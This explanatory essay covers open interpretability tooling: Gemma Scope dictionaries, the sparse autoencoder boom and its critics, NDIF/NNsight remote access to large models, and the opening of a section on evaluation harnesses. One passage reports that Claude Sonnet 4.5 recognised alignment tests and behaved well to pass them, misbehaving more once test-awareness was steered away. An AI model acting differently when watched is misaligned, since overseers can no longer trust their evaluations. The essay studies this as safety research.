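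A second test used transcoders that the library's developers had trained themselves. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Gemma 2 2B gave "Austin" a probability of 44%. The graph contained features for Texas, although the word doesn't appear in the prompt. When the researchers reversed the Texas features and amplified features for California, "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%, and "Austin" fell to 9%. The change in answers is better evidence than the graph alone because it shows that the model uses an intermediate step about the state.

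The graphs often leave out features that matter for attention, and where the transcoders reproduce the model badly, much of the graph leads back to unexplained error. Each graph covers only one prompt, and people still label and group its features largely by hand.

Hanna and colleagues could have managed without Gemma Scope, since they trained transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and for Qwen 3 models up to 14B. But Gemma 2 2B was at first the only model on which a newcomer could run the library for free in Google Colab, so having a ready-made set of transcoders for it probably helped. The library also uses TransformerLens by default to run the model, and Neuronpedia hosts a version that needs no programming. A student who traces a circuit there benefits from at least three earlier projects without installing any of them.

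### Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind announced *Gemma Scope 2* on 19 December 2025. It covers all sizes of the newer Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in original and chat versions. The team stored about 110 petabytes of data, around five times as much as for the first release, and trained over a trillion parameters.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, added transcoders for every layer of every model. They also trained some dictionaries that span several layers, because a model can spread one feature over many. These take much more computing to train. If each layer's features can contribute to every later layer, the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers, so doubling a model's depth roughly quadruples them. The team reduced the computing with specialised code and by starting from the finished single-layer dictionaries,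 but trained full cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models.

McDougall, who led the project, also wrote ARENA's interpretability tutorials. Google DeepMind's forum post *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* said the course would switch to the new dictionaries, so its students will learn on them as earlier ones learned on TransformerLens. The post also advises newcomers to download the files for a few residual stream layers if they want to do steering, and the full set of transcoders if they want to study circuits.

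By the time of the larger release, Google DeepMind had given fundamental SAE research a lower priority after disappointing comparisons with simpler methods. McDougall and colleagues wrote that they were less excited about new SAE designs than about large-scale circuit analysis and practical tasks such as debugging strange behaviour.

### What people did with it

Google DeepMind credits the first Gemma Scope with enabling research on hallucination (a model's confident false statements), on finding a model's secret knowledge, and on training safer models. *HalluSAE* (2026), a study of hallucination detection, used the release's 131,072-feature SAEs at all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B and ran them on eight consumer Nvidia RTX 4090 cards. Training those SAEs the way Google DeepMind did would have required storing over 4 PiB of activations.

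*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) also needed every layer. It uses Gemma Scope 2 on models up to 27B to check whether automatic feature labels still hold when the text changes language, script or wording. The researchers used the public SAEs and labels because they wanted to audit what people in the field use. A third study, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), used Gemma Scope 2 to examine what further training changes inside a model, a question that both Gemma Scope papers list as an open problem.

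Releasing the dictionaries for free also lets researchers check them with little compute. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested released SAEs on at most 150,000 activations each, whereas training had taken billions. The study measured the share of the variation in activations that an SAE fails to reproduce. For one SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, that share was 0.245 overall but 0.305 for ordinary content, without the effect of a few abnormally large activations that lowered the overall figure. At layer 6 the gap was only about 6%.

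Much other work uses a small part of the suite. The study of literary primitives examined a single layer of Gemma 2 9B for features of style and emotion, topics far from alignment. It also found that Gemma Scope gives all its directions the same length, while those in Llama Scope, a similar set for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, vary in length by more than a factor of two. Newcomers may not realize that multiplying a feature's direction by the same number in both models therefore doesn't change their activations by the same amount.

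The supply of dictionaries also affects which models people study. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which looks for the features behind a chatbot's assistant character, used Gemma 3 4B partly because it was among the most modern models with official SAEs. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) covers seven models, all of which already had released SAEs. Gemma Scope 2 supplied the SAEs for three of them. Researchers without a large budget study models that already have SAEs, just as TransformerLens's users stayed with the models it supported.

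There is no good count of Gemma Scope's users. On HuggingFace, Google's *Gemma Scope 2* landing page doesn't track downloads. The figures for the tools around it give some idea of the growth:

| Tool | Date | Count |
|---|---|---|
| SAELens | 1 June 2024 | 53 GitHub stars; 2,577 downloads in a month |
| Neuronpedia | 31 March 2025 | Over 60 million features on 11 models |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma Scope 2 only | 28 January 2026 | Over 64 million features on 10 models |
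| SAELens | 26 February 2026 | 1,220 GitHub stars |
| Neuronpedia's code | 14 April 2026 | 794 GitHub stars |

The SAELens figures come from Ecosyste.ms' *sae-lens* and SourcePulse's *SAELens*, and the Gemma Scope 2 figure comes from *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026). SAELens had 23 times as many stars in 2026 as it did two months before Gemma Scope came out. But the library was only about two months old at the first count, and SAEs were becoming popular anyway, so the rise is weak evidence of how much Gemma Scope contributed.

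A feature dictionary works only for the model it came from and that model's close relatives, so each new generation of models needs a new set. Other groups have made some of these sets, including Llama Scope, from Fudan University's OpenMOSS team, and Qwen Scope, which Alibaba made for its own models. The Gemma 4 dictionaries listed on Neuronpedia were made by David Chanin, SAELens's main developer, rather than by Google DeepMind. Neuronpedia has meanwhile shifted its focus to newer methods, such as translating activations directly into English, and these are most of the headline topics in its *The Residual Stream* posts from May to October 2026.

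## The sparse autoencoder boom and whether tools caused it

SAEs were already the busiest subject in mechanistic interpretability when Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in July 2024. Eight months later the same team announced that it was making SAE research a lower priority. Free tools were in use throughout, but the dates and the participants' own accounts mostly suggest that the boom had other causes.

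### From a one-layer model to Golden Gate Claude

Garriga-Alonso, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, traces SAEs for language models to two teams in 2023, one at the AI safety company Conjecture and one at Anthropic. Anthropic's first results came from a small one-layer model.

In May 2024 Anthropic reported that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also found interpretable features in a large model. It then briefly let the public talk to Golden Gate Claude, a version of its chatbot that constantly brought up the Golden Gate Bridge because staff had turned up the feature for it. Many researchers took up SAEs, and much of their effort went into improving the SAEs themselves. For example, the usual L1 penalty tended to leave some features permanently inactive, which a technique called "ghost grads" was meant to prevent. Top-K SAEs keep only the k strongest features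 on each token. Crosscoders train one dictionary on several models at once to show which concepts the models share.

Some people had doubts from the start. *EIS XIII* (2024), a critique written the day Anthropic's May paper came out, accuses the company of overselling its results and ignoring earlier work on interpretability illusions, in which a component seems to have a clear meaning that it doesn't have. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) pointed out a problem that many people outside the field had missed. If a researcher replaces the residual stream at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Nanda replied that nobody knew how to evaluate an SAE's quality.

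By the end of 2024 Nanda was treating this as the main question. The abstract of his talk *Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), given at a workshop of the large AI conference NeurIPS, calls SAEs "a big focus" of recent work and says the talk will assess how well they have worked.

### Harmful intent: SAEs against a linear probe

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in March 2025 that if SAEs were a big step forward, they should already make something possible that was hard before. To test this, the team chose a task like the jailbreak experiment that Nanda described to 80,000 Hours, in which a probe detects harmful requests from a model's activations.

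The team expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts. Besides the real signal, a probe can learn accidents of the dataset, such as a difference in punctuation between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe limited to a few SAE features should be less likely to learn these accidents, provided the features match the concepts the model uses.

To test this, the team trained its probes on 4,046 prompts, some of which disguised a harmful request. It then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with kinds of disguise absent from the training set. Both sets also included harmless requests that quoted alarming text, for example to ask how many words it contained.

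The simplest method was a dense linear probe, which uses all 3,584 numbers in the activation, taken here from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The dense probe scored 1.0 in training and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts.

A probe that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, the SAE probe fitted the training data and did nearly as well on new prompts of the same kind, but it was clearly worse than the dense probe on unfamiliar prompts. The team had predicted the opposite. The gap was small in absolute terms, since even a probe with five features scored fairly close to the dense probe.

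The team suspected its SAEs were the problem. Gemma Scope's chat SAEs were trained on web-style text formatted as user prompts, with none of the model's replies. Fine-tuning them on real chat data closed about half the gap to the dense probe, and training new SAEs from scratch on chat data did no better.

In another check, the team trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activation x. The table gives the drop in score compared with a probe trained on x.

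| SAE | Training prompts | New prompts, same kind | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On familiar prompts, the SAE loses almost none of the information the probe uses, but on unfamiliar prompts the loss for Gemma Scope is about 27 times as large.

The SAEs did help in one way. An early version of the probe relied on a feature that seemed to respond to question marks, which led the team to realise that only the harmless examples in its data contained questions. The team removed this and similar differences before the final comparison. These changes also helped the dense probe, so the comparison was slightly biased against SAEs.

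### 113 datasets and stronger baselines

Harmful intent is only one concept, and a fuzzy one. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested many more, using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks such as whether a headline had run on a newspaper's front page. Most of the experiments used Gemma 2 9B with SAEs from Gemma Scope, and the team repeated the main ones on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

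The experiment measured how much a practitioner would gain from adding SAE probes to the usual methods:

1. Train several standard classifiers on the raw activations.
2. Choose the one that does best on validation data, and record its score on separate test data.
3. Add SAE probes to the set of candidates and repeat both steps.
4. Subtract the first test score from the second.

The team expected SAEs to lose when data was plentiful, because the reconstruction discards information. So it made the tasks harder by using as few as two examples, making one class much rarer than the other, flipping up to half the labels, or testing on a different kind of text. SAE probes gave no consistent advantage under any of these conditions. Newer SAE designs weren't significantly better than older ones.

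In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the paper, Kantamneni and Engels describe repeatedly getting excited too soon. Combining SAE features from every token in a prompt raised the SAE probes' win rate from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the standard probes still used only the last token. Once a standard probe could also use the whole prompt, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. Several other promising results disappeared in the same way.

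These two studies are less independent than they look. Kantamneni and Engels did their work in Nanda's MATS stream, and Nanda and Rajamanoharan are co-authors. Smith and colleagues also cited negative results from other groups on steering, making a model forget something, and detecting deception. The steering result is the most contested. Stanford's *Methodological disaster zone* lists both AxBench, a benchmark on which simple methods beat SAEs, and a later paper that, according to its title, found that SAEs can outperform those methods.

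### The argument that the field over-invested

Smith and colleagues speculated that the interpretability community was "somewhat over invested in SAEs", though they had no head count to show this. They argued that so much effort made most sense while SAEs might transform all of interpretability. Once SAEs looked like one useful tool among several, some of the people improving them would probably have done more good elsewhere. Their doubts about SAEs didn't rest only on their own experiment. They also thought that if SAEs were a breakthrough, examples of them beating simple methods should have been easier to find.

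Google DeepMind's team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, so this was also a judgement on its own work. The team went further in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, writing that in hindsight it should have measured progress with proxy tasks instead of sparsity and reconstruction error. A proxy task is a test on today's models that stands in for a goal that matters later. In one example, researchers secretly train a goal into a model, and colleagues who don't know the goal try to find it. Reconstruction error was harder to interpret, because perfect reconstruction, though valuable, was unrealistic, and nobody could say what a somewhat smaller error allowed a researcher to do.

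The team's main example of a better approach came from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model was recognising the tests and behaving well in order to pass them. A group led by Jack Lindsey used a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the next day, described the method as a subtraction:

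v = a(prompt about being tested) − a(prompt about talking to a real user)

a′ = a − αv

Here a is an activation and α sets the strength of the change. With the vector v subtracted, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved roughly 8% of the time. Google DeepMind raised the possibility that v might contain something besides awareness of being tested, so that subtracting it caused the bad behaviour directly, but thought this unlikely.

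SAEs didn't beat a vector computed from a single pair of prompts, although the team had once expected them to be especially good at this kind of steering. A beginner can compute a vector like this on an open-weight model with a few lines of TransformerLens code and without an SAE.

Google DeepMind was less sure about the wider field, saying it was "pretty hard to tell" whether ambitious reverse-engineering was really overcrowded. It was still interested in using SAEs to find evidence that a model might be scheming, but noted that such work was no longer very neglected.

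### Replies from the defenders

Garriga-Alonso, whose own research had not benefited from SAEs, called the reaction an overcorrection. SAEs reproduce only about 80% of the variation in activations, but many of their features are interpretable, and researchers can still trace circuits with them by treating the unexplained remainder as an extra part of the circuit. If the remainder matters a lot, the researcher knows not to trust that circuit. Garriga-Alonso also thought that better engineering, or a better theory of how models store concepts, could improve SAEs a good deal.

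Sam Marks, whose work made those circuits possible, argued in an exchange with Nanda that sparse probing doesn't show whether SAEs have found a crisp and complete set of concepts, because even a perfect SAE might have no small group of features that matched a label people had chosen. A commenter on Kantamneni and Engels's post made a similar point and added that the experiments used the same layer for every task. Engels and Kantamneni conceded in the discussion that the layer choice slightly favoured the standard probes, and that the results mattered little to anyone who wanted SAEs only for discovering unexpected features.

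This objection is good, but it supports a smaller claim than the one that attracted people to SAEs. Many had hoped for a complete and accurate list of everything a model represents, which they could search for dangerous concepts. That search fails if harmful intent is missing from the list or scattered over many entries, whatever the reason. By the end of 2025, Nanda and the defenders of SAEs largely agreed that SAEs were good at suggesting hypotheses about a model that nobody had thought of, and that simple methods were better at detecting or changing a concept the researcher could already name.

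### What happened to SAEs in 2026

The evidence against SAEs as a complete account of a model has since grown stronger. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) ran a synthetic test in which the true features were known in advance, and SAEs recovered only 9% of them.

A more radical challenge came from Goodfire, an interpretability company that had released its own SAEs. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the early evidence that models mix unrelated concepts in the same neurons. The best-known evidence came from the image model InceptionV1, where almost no neurons in the last layer made sense. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and extends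 it to language models. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, found the work convincing but noted that outsiders can't check whether it applies to the leading companies' unpublished architectures. If Cammarata is right, newcomers could study a new model without waiting for someone to train a dictionary for it.

Researchers kept using SAEs in the meantime. In a June 2026 report on a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Der, Kamath and Thompson called them "a valuable tool" and introduced a new variant, the turn-averaged SAE (*Circuits Updates*). By October, though, another project in the same programme had produced a different tool, the J++ lens, which uses one linear map per layer to read out the concepts a model is representing there (Ayonrinde and Lindsey 2026, *Circuits Updates*). The developers released the code and the trained lenses,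 and Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration.

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team followed Google DeepMind's in changing its priorities. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly aimed to understand a model's mechanisms fully by breaking it into interpretable parts, but now gives priority to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Full understanding had proved difficult, and the need for quicker results had grown. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output catches less. Anthropic also increasingly has to explain why its models misbehaved in real incidents. The team already monitors models with tools that translate activations into text, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

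### Did free tools start the boom?

Gemma Scope was a product of the boom rather than its cause, because it came out about two months after Golden Gate Claude, when SAE research was near its height. Entry was cheap, since TransformerLens was available from the beginning and a small set of SAEs cost about a dollar to train. But TransformerLens already existed in 2022, and the rush came only after Anthropic's papers. Cheap tools may have been necessary for so many people to join, but they don't explain why people wanted to join when they did.

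Garriga-Alonso attributes much of the boom to Nanda's charisma and the number of excited young people Nanda was mentoring. *EIS XIII* mentions the stream of promotional posts from Anthropic and its employees after each paper. Neither explanation is based on measurements, and Garriga-Alonso didn't follow the boom at its peak. Still, both fit the dates better than the idea that tools caused the boom. They also fit the way it ended, since Garriga-Alonso names Google DeepMind's post as the turning point. This looks like a bandwagon, in which people commit to an approach and later leave it partly because others do.

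The effect of the free dictionaries once the boom was under way is harder to measure. No one seems to have published a count of SAE papers by year. The *Sparse Coding* entry in Arb Research's survey lists many papers but covers too short a period to show a trend. Even yearly totals wouldn't isolate this effect, because Gemma Scope and Golden Gate Claude appeared in the same summer. Comparing the number of SAE papers on Gemma 2 with the number on similar models without free dictionaries would be more useful.

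The dictionaries probably did more to prolong SAE research than to start it. A major objection to SAEs is the large upfront cost of training them, but Google DeepMind has already paid it, so anyone else can try one in an afternoon. The team recommends starting with the simplest methods, but adds that researchers who already have trained transcoders should treat them as a standard tool. It could therefore be reasonable for a team to stop training new dictionaries and for a student to keep using the existing ones. Google DeepMind even released Gemma Scope 2 nine months after lowering the priority of SAE research. Whether continued SAE research is a waste depends on how the SAEs are used. Critics recommend using them to search for unexpected features, but not adding one more SAE probe to a classification task.

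Gemma Scope also made the negative results quicker to obtain and harder to dismiss. Kantamneni and Engels could spend their time on datasets and baselines because they didn't have to train SAEs for their main experiments. Neuronpedia also made it much easier for them to find errors in their datasets, although standard methods eventually found similar ones. Smith and colleagues fine-tuned the existing SAEs because this was the fastest way to experiment. If either group had tested only SAEs it had trained itself, defenders of SAEs could have blamed poor training. That objection was much weaker for a well-funded public set that many of them used.

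But the lack of Gemma Scope didn't delay the test. A researcher could have run a rough version in early 2024 with a few small SAEs, a labelled dataset and a linear probe. Google DeepMind had far more than that, yet Nanda said he hadn't learned much in the first half of the year, because his team was working to improve its reconstruction scores.

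## The National Deep Inference Fabric: shared access to very large models

TransformerLens and Gemma Scope help researchers who can run a model themselves, but few can run the largest open-weight models. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) put the practical limit for most academics at about 100 billion parameters. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) hosts larger models on shared machines and lets researchers read and change the models' activations over the internet for free. ("Inference" means running a trained model.) David Bau directs the project at Northeastern University in Boston, and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds it.

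### The gap between models studied and models released

In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) surveyed the models used in interpretability research before describing their system. They started from the 411 works cited in a 2024 review of the field and kept the 184 that ran experiments on open-weight transformers and appeared in 2019 or later. For each paper, they recorded the largest model used and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns about 25%.

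Most of the papers studied models far weaker than the best open ones. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored under 40%. The gap in size also grew. The median open-weight model released in 2019–2020 had 2.7 times as many parameters as the median model studied in the papers, and by 2024 the ratio was 10.3.

The survey has some weaknesses. The works a review cites aren't a random sample, and a paper from spring 2023 reflects choices its authors made in 2022. Some models, mostly older ones similar to Google's BERT, had no MMLU score, so the team used the score of a similarly sized model. These problems could shift the 60.6% somewhat but are unlikely to explain a tenfold gap in size.

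### Barriers, habit, or small models being enough

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues concluded that a shortage of capable open models couldn't be the whole explanation, and that engineering and infrastructure barriers may be part of it. For the largest models, those barriers must be part of it. At the usual precision each parameter takes two bytes, so the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model at the time, fill 810 GB of memory on their own. Holding them takes at least eleven of the 80 GB graphics cards that well-equipped labs use, plus code to split the model among them. Llama 3.1 70B needs 140 GB, or two such cards.

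But an 8-billion-parameter model needs only 16 GB of memory, which fits on one good GPU. The difficulty of hosting a 405B model can't explain why someone studied GPT-2 small when an 8B model was available. Habit and convenience are more likely reasons, since the tutorials and published circuits already used GPT-2 small.

Small models may also be enough. A researcher can use a twelve-layer model to learn how attention heads copy a repeated pattern. Larger models matter when the behaviour being studied requires greater capability, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognising its alignment tests. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues cite five works to support the view that many capabilities appear only in the largest models. One of the five argues nearly the opposite, that many apparent jumps in ability result from how researchers choose to score it.

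Counting models can't distinguish between these explanations. It would be more informative to offer researchers free access to a large model and see whether they use it.

### Changing three neurons

Researchers use NDIF through NNsight, a Python library from the same team that extends PyTorch. In the paper's introductory example, the researcher gives Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the" and forces three neurons in one middle layer to the value 10 at the last token. This makes the model invert the meaning of its answer, for instance by producing "lie" where it would have produced "truth". The edit takes six lines with PyTorch's own hooks and three with NNsight:

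```
with lm.trace(prompt, remote=True):
    mlp.input[:, -1, neurons] = 10
    out = lm.output.save()
```

The first line opens a trace, a block of code that describes what should happen while the model runs. The second sets the three neurons, whose indices the researcher listed earlier, at the last token (−1). The third saves the model's output, because NNsight discards every value the researcher doesn't save.

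Setting `remote=True` sends the experiment to NDIF. Without it, the same code runs on the researcher's own machine. For remote experiments, the researcher never downloads the weights. NNsight instead builds an empty copy of the model that records only the shape of each component, which fits on a laptop even for a 405B model. A student can therefore debug an experiment on a small model at home, then run it on a larger one by changing the model's name and adding `remote=True`. The student still has to find the right neurons in the larger model, because the neuron numbers don't carry over.

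### The intervention graph

In the version that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, a remote experiment goes through these steps:

1. Inside the trace, NNsight doesn't carry out the researcher's operations. It records each one as a node in a graph.
2. When the block ends, NNsight writes this intervention graph as text and sends it to NDIF.
3. NDIF places the request in a queue for the chosen model.
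4. The model processes the prompt. Whenever it reaches a component that the graph mentions, the matching part of the graph runs, and the model carries on with the result.
5. NDIF returns the saved values.

The model's own computation is also a graph, with a set V of values and a set A of operations. The researcher's additions form a second graph with values V′ and operations A′, and two kinds of connection join them:

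getters: G ⊆ V × A′

setters: S ⊆ V′ × A

A getter passes a value from the model to one of the researcher's operations, and a setter passes a result back to the model. In the example, a getter fetches the layer's neurons, one operation overwrites three of them, and a setter returns the altered list. The combined graph must not contain a loop, so an edit to layer 16 can't depend on a value from layer 20 in the same run, because the model computes layer 16 first.

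The graph makes sharing safer. Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool, let researchers attach any code, so each user needed a separate copy of the model. With a graph, the server receives a list of known operations. Another group can also store the graph and rerun it without rebuilding the original lab's software.

NNsight has since changed its method. According to its documentation, the library now extracts the researcher's code from the block and runs it in a separate thread, which waits for the model to produce each value. Users still write almost the same lines, and the `remote=True` switch still works in version 0.8.4, released in November 2026.

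### One copy of the model, many users

On an ordinary university cluster, each researcher reserves machines and loads a private copy of the model. NDIF loads one copy and runs everyone's requests on it in turn. An edit lasts only for its own run, and users work with a copy of the parameters, so nobody can damage the model for anyone else. When a model spans many cards, every card gets the whole graph. If an edit needs a value scattered over several cards, NDIF assembles the value, applies the edit and splits the result up again.

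Users who share a model take turns, so they have to queue. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues simulated between 1 and 100 people sending small requests to Llama 3.1 8B on a single GPU. The median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users and became less predictable. As a hypothetical example, if each job held the model for two seconds and 100 people submitted jobs at once, the average wait would be about 100 seconds. The team planned to reduce waiting by processing several users' prompts in one pass.

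### Speed compared with a private cluster and with Petals

The team timed activation patching on a batch of 32 prompts from the John-and-Mary task, both on a cluster node of its own and through NDIF. The table gives some of the results in seconds. Loading happens once per session and patching happens on every run, so the last column, calculated from the others, gives the number of runs after which the private cluster is ahead:

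runs = (loading time saved by NDIF) / (extra time per run on NDIF)

| Model | Loading, own cluster | Loading, NDIF | Patching, own cluster | Patching, NDIF | Break-even runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 1 |
| OPT 6.7B | 3.5 | 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 11 |
| OPT 66B | 23.7 | 0.4 | 1.89 | 2.74 | 27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.6 | 0.7 | 1.99 | 2.37 | 114 |

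Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that remote execution improves runtime for models of 3 billion parameters or more. Their figures support this only if loading time is included, because the patching itself was slower on NDIF at every model size. A patching experiment of 200 runs on the 70B model would take about 7.4 minutes on the private cluster and 7.9 on NDIF, excluding any queueing. NNsight can bundle many runs into one request, which should narrow the difference.

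So NDIF offers little extra speed to a lab that already owns the hardware. The comparison leaves out the people NDIF was built for, who don't have a cluster and so can't use the 7.4-minute option.

Petals is another way to share the cost of running a large model. Volunteers each host a few layers on their own machines, and the model's intermediate results pass from one machine to the next. To edit an activation, the researcher downloads it, changes it and sends it back. The NDIF team ran private copies of Petals and NDIF over a network of about 60 MB a second. The two systems were about equally fast when the researcher wanted only the model's output, but NDIF was much faster for activation patching, because it made the edit and calculated the score on the server and returned only the score.

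### What researchers did with a free 70B model

NDIF's code is open, so others can set up their own service. A group at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany did this as part of a master's programme, creating the European Deep Inference Fabric (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025, *eDIF*). They tested it from 12 May to 25 June 2025. They advertised free access by email and on Discord, received 29 applications and admitted 16 researchers from seven countries.

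The group chose people partly because they needed heavy computing. The three main models it offered them were GPT-2 small and DeepSeek's 8B and 70B models derived from Llama. The researchers mostly used the two smaller models and only occasionally used the 70B. This is the best available evidence on why interpretability papers use small models, and it counts against limited hardware being the main reason.

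The evidence from the pilot isn't decisive, because the pilot was short and some of the GPT-2 requests were probably rehearsals. Models that spanned several GPUs sometimes crashed, so the 70B model was also the least reliable of the three. Users asked for bigger models in their feedback, but their most common feature requests were for modern compact models such as Qwen and Gemma 3.

Sharing also wasted some of the hardware, because two models couldn't use the same card. Of the server's eight cards, the 70B model took five, the 8B model took two, and GPT-2 small, which fits easily on a laptop, took a whole 48 GB card.

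Usage grew to over 700 requests on the busiest day, near the end of the pilot. Some users waited up to 30 minutes to download activations. About half of the questionnaire respondents estimated that the service saved them 10% to 30% of their time, and a third estimated 30% to 50%. Heithoff and colleagues admit that few people answered, and reported percentages such as 83.3% could have come from as few as six respondents.

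### Who pays, and who can use it

The NSF's grant gives NDIF much more support than an open-source library usually gets. TransformerLens depended for a while on one maintainer's appeal for $10,000, while NDIF lists five professors, three software engineers and an outreach manager. NDIF also works with a network of 63 universities and colleges on training. Its machines are part of Delta, an NSF-backed supercomputer at the University of Illinois.

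NDIF's home page, *Cracking open AI's black box*, listed eight H200 GPUs and 24 older A40s in mid-2026. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B were "hot", or ready to use. Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 were "warm", which presumably means NDIF loads them on request. Keeping the 405B loaded would take over 70% of the H200s' memory, so the largest models, which are the best reason for a shared service, are also the hardest to keep ready. Users can have other models deployed on demand, including checkpoints from partway through training.

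By then NDIF counted more than 110 published papers using its service or NNsight, and over 1,200 members on its Discord server. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* adds a count of more than 100 universities and labs. These figures don't show how many of the users were new to interpretability, or how much of the research needed the shared machines, since anyone can run NNsight on their own hardware.

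Users need only a free account and one installation command to start, and a web app called Workbench lets them work without writing code. But according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the NSF-funded machines are for researchers and students with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. *Remote Execution*, part of the documentation for lmprobe, an independent library for training probes, warns users of this restriction and says the library's remote feature hasn't been fully tested. Researchers at small institutions outside the United States, who may need free computing most, must find a US collaborator or a service like the one in Ansbach.

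### Whether the models in papers have grown

Nobody seems to have repeated the count of models since 2024. *NDIF*, a 2026 conference abstract introducing the Northeastern team's tools to neuroscientists, still relies on the same 184 papers.

The 2026 sparse autoencoder studies described earlier mostly used models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, largely because dictionaries were available for them. These models are far larger than GPT-2 small, but the largest open models have also grown, from Llama's 405 billion parameters to DeepSeek R1's 671 billion, so the size gap between the models studied and the largest open models may not have closed.

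The MMLU gap has probably shrunk because small models have improved. One that runs on a single consumer card can now score well above 40%, so a repeat of the survey could find a figure far below 60.6% even if no researcher had moved to a larger model. Capability may be a better measure than size for alignment research, which aims to study models that can do worrying things. By that measure, much of the credit for narrowing the gap goes to the companies that released better small models.

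Researchers could use the US-only rule to estimate the effect of NDIF itself. They could compare the largest models used in papers from American universities without big clusters and in papers from similar European universities, before and after the service opened. If access mattered, the American papers should have moved to larger models faster. The comparison would be imperfect because American groups may also have gained computing from other grants, and a European group with an American co-author can use NDIF.

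### What remains expensive

NDIF works best for experiments that send and receive little data. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues provide code for training a linear probe on the 405B model without downloading any activations, and for training a small adapter on the 70B model. NDIF is less suited to changing a model's own parameters, a need that hosted fine-tuning services meet only in part.

Work that needs a large store of activations is still hard. One layer of Llama 3.1 70B produces 8,192 numbers per token, so a million tokens at two bytes a number come to about 16 GB. At 60 MB a second, downloading them takes about four and a half minutes for one layer and six hours for all 80. A million tokens is also a tiny fraction of the billions Google DeepMind used to train Gemma Scope. Users in Ansbach reported that the lack of support for training dictionaries on the server hindered them.

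NDIF's selection can also lag behind new open models. The largest Llama it offers dates from July 2024, and DeepSeek R1 dates from January 2025. According to Jetstream's *Inference Service Overview*, another academic service, which lets researchers chat with hosted models, removed DeepSeek R1 in May 2026 and had added Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B by October. Keeping older models available lets other groups check earlier results, but a group that wants to study this year's largest model on NDIF has to request it, and there may not be room.

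Closed models remain unavailable through NDIF. Bau hoped companies would eventually offer them through NNsight, so that outsiders could run experiments without having the weights. To prevent theft, he proposed limiting downloads so that copying a model would take many months even if all users combined their bandwidth.

That would be a severe limit. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 TB, so stretching its download over six months would allow all users together about 0.13 MB a second. At that rate, the 16 GB of activations above would take about 35 hours to download, even with no other users. Bau responds that researchers can do all their legitimate work on the server and download very little. That is true of patching and probes, but larger jobs would need much better support. The models that NDIF advertised in 2026 were all open-weight, and Anthropic's own staff ran the experiment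 that revealed how Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaves when it doesn't recognise a test.

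## Inspect: an open evaluation harness and the growth of safety testing

Evaluations usually need no access to a model's internals, so for a long time the main barrier to entry was engineering. Each group wrote its own code to question a model, score the answers and keep records. A shared evaluation harness takes over this work.

### One exam, three marks

In 2023 users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA 65B scored far lower there on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of general knowledge, than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the gap to the code. Three programs for running MMLU gave different scores on the same questions:

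| Model | Original MMLU code | HELM | LM Evaluation Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
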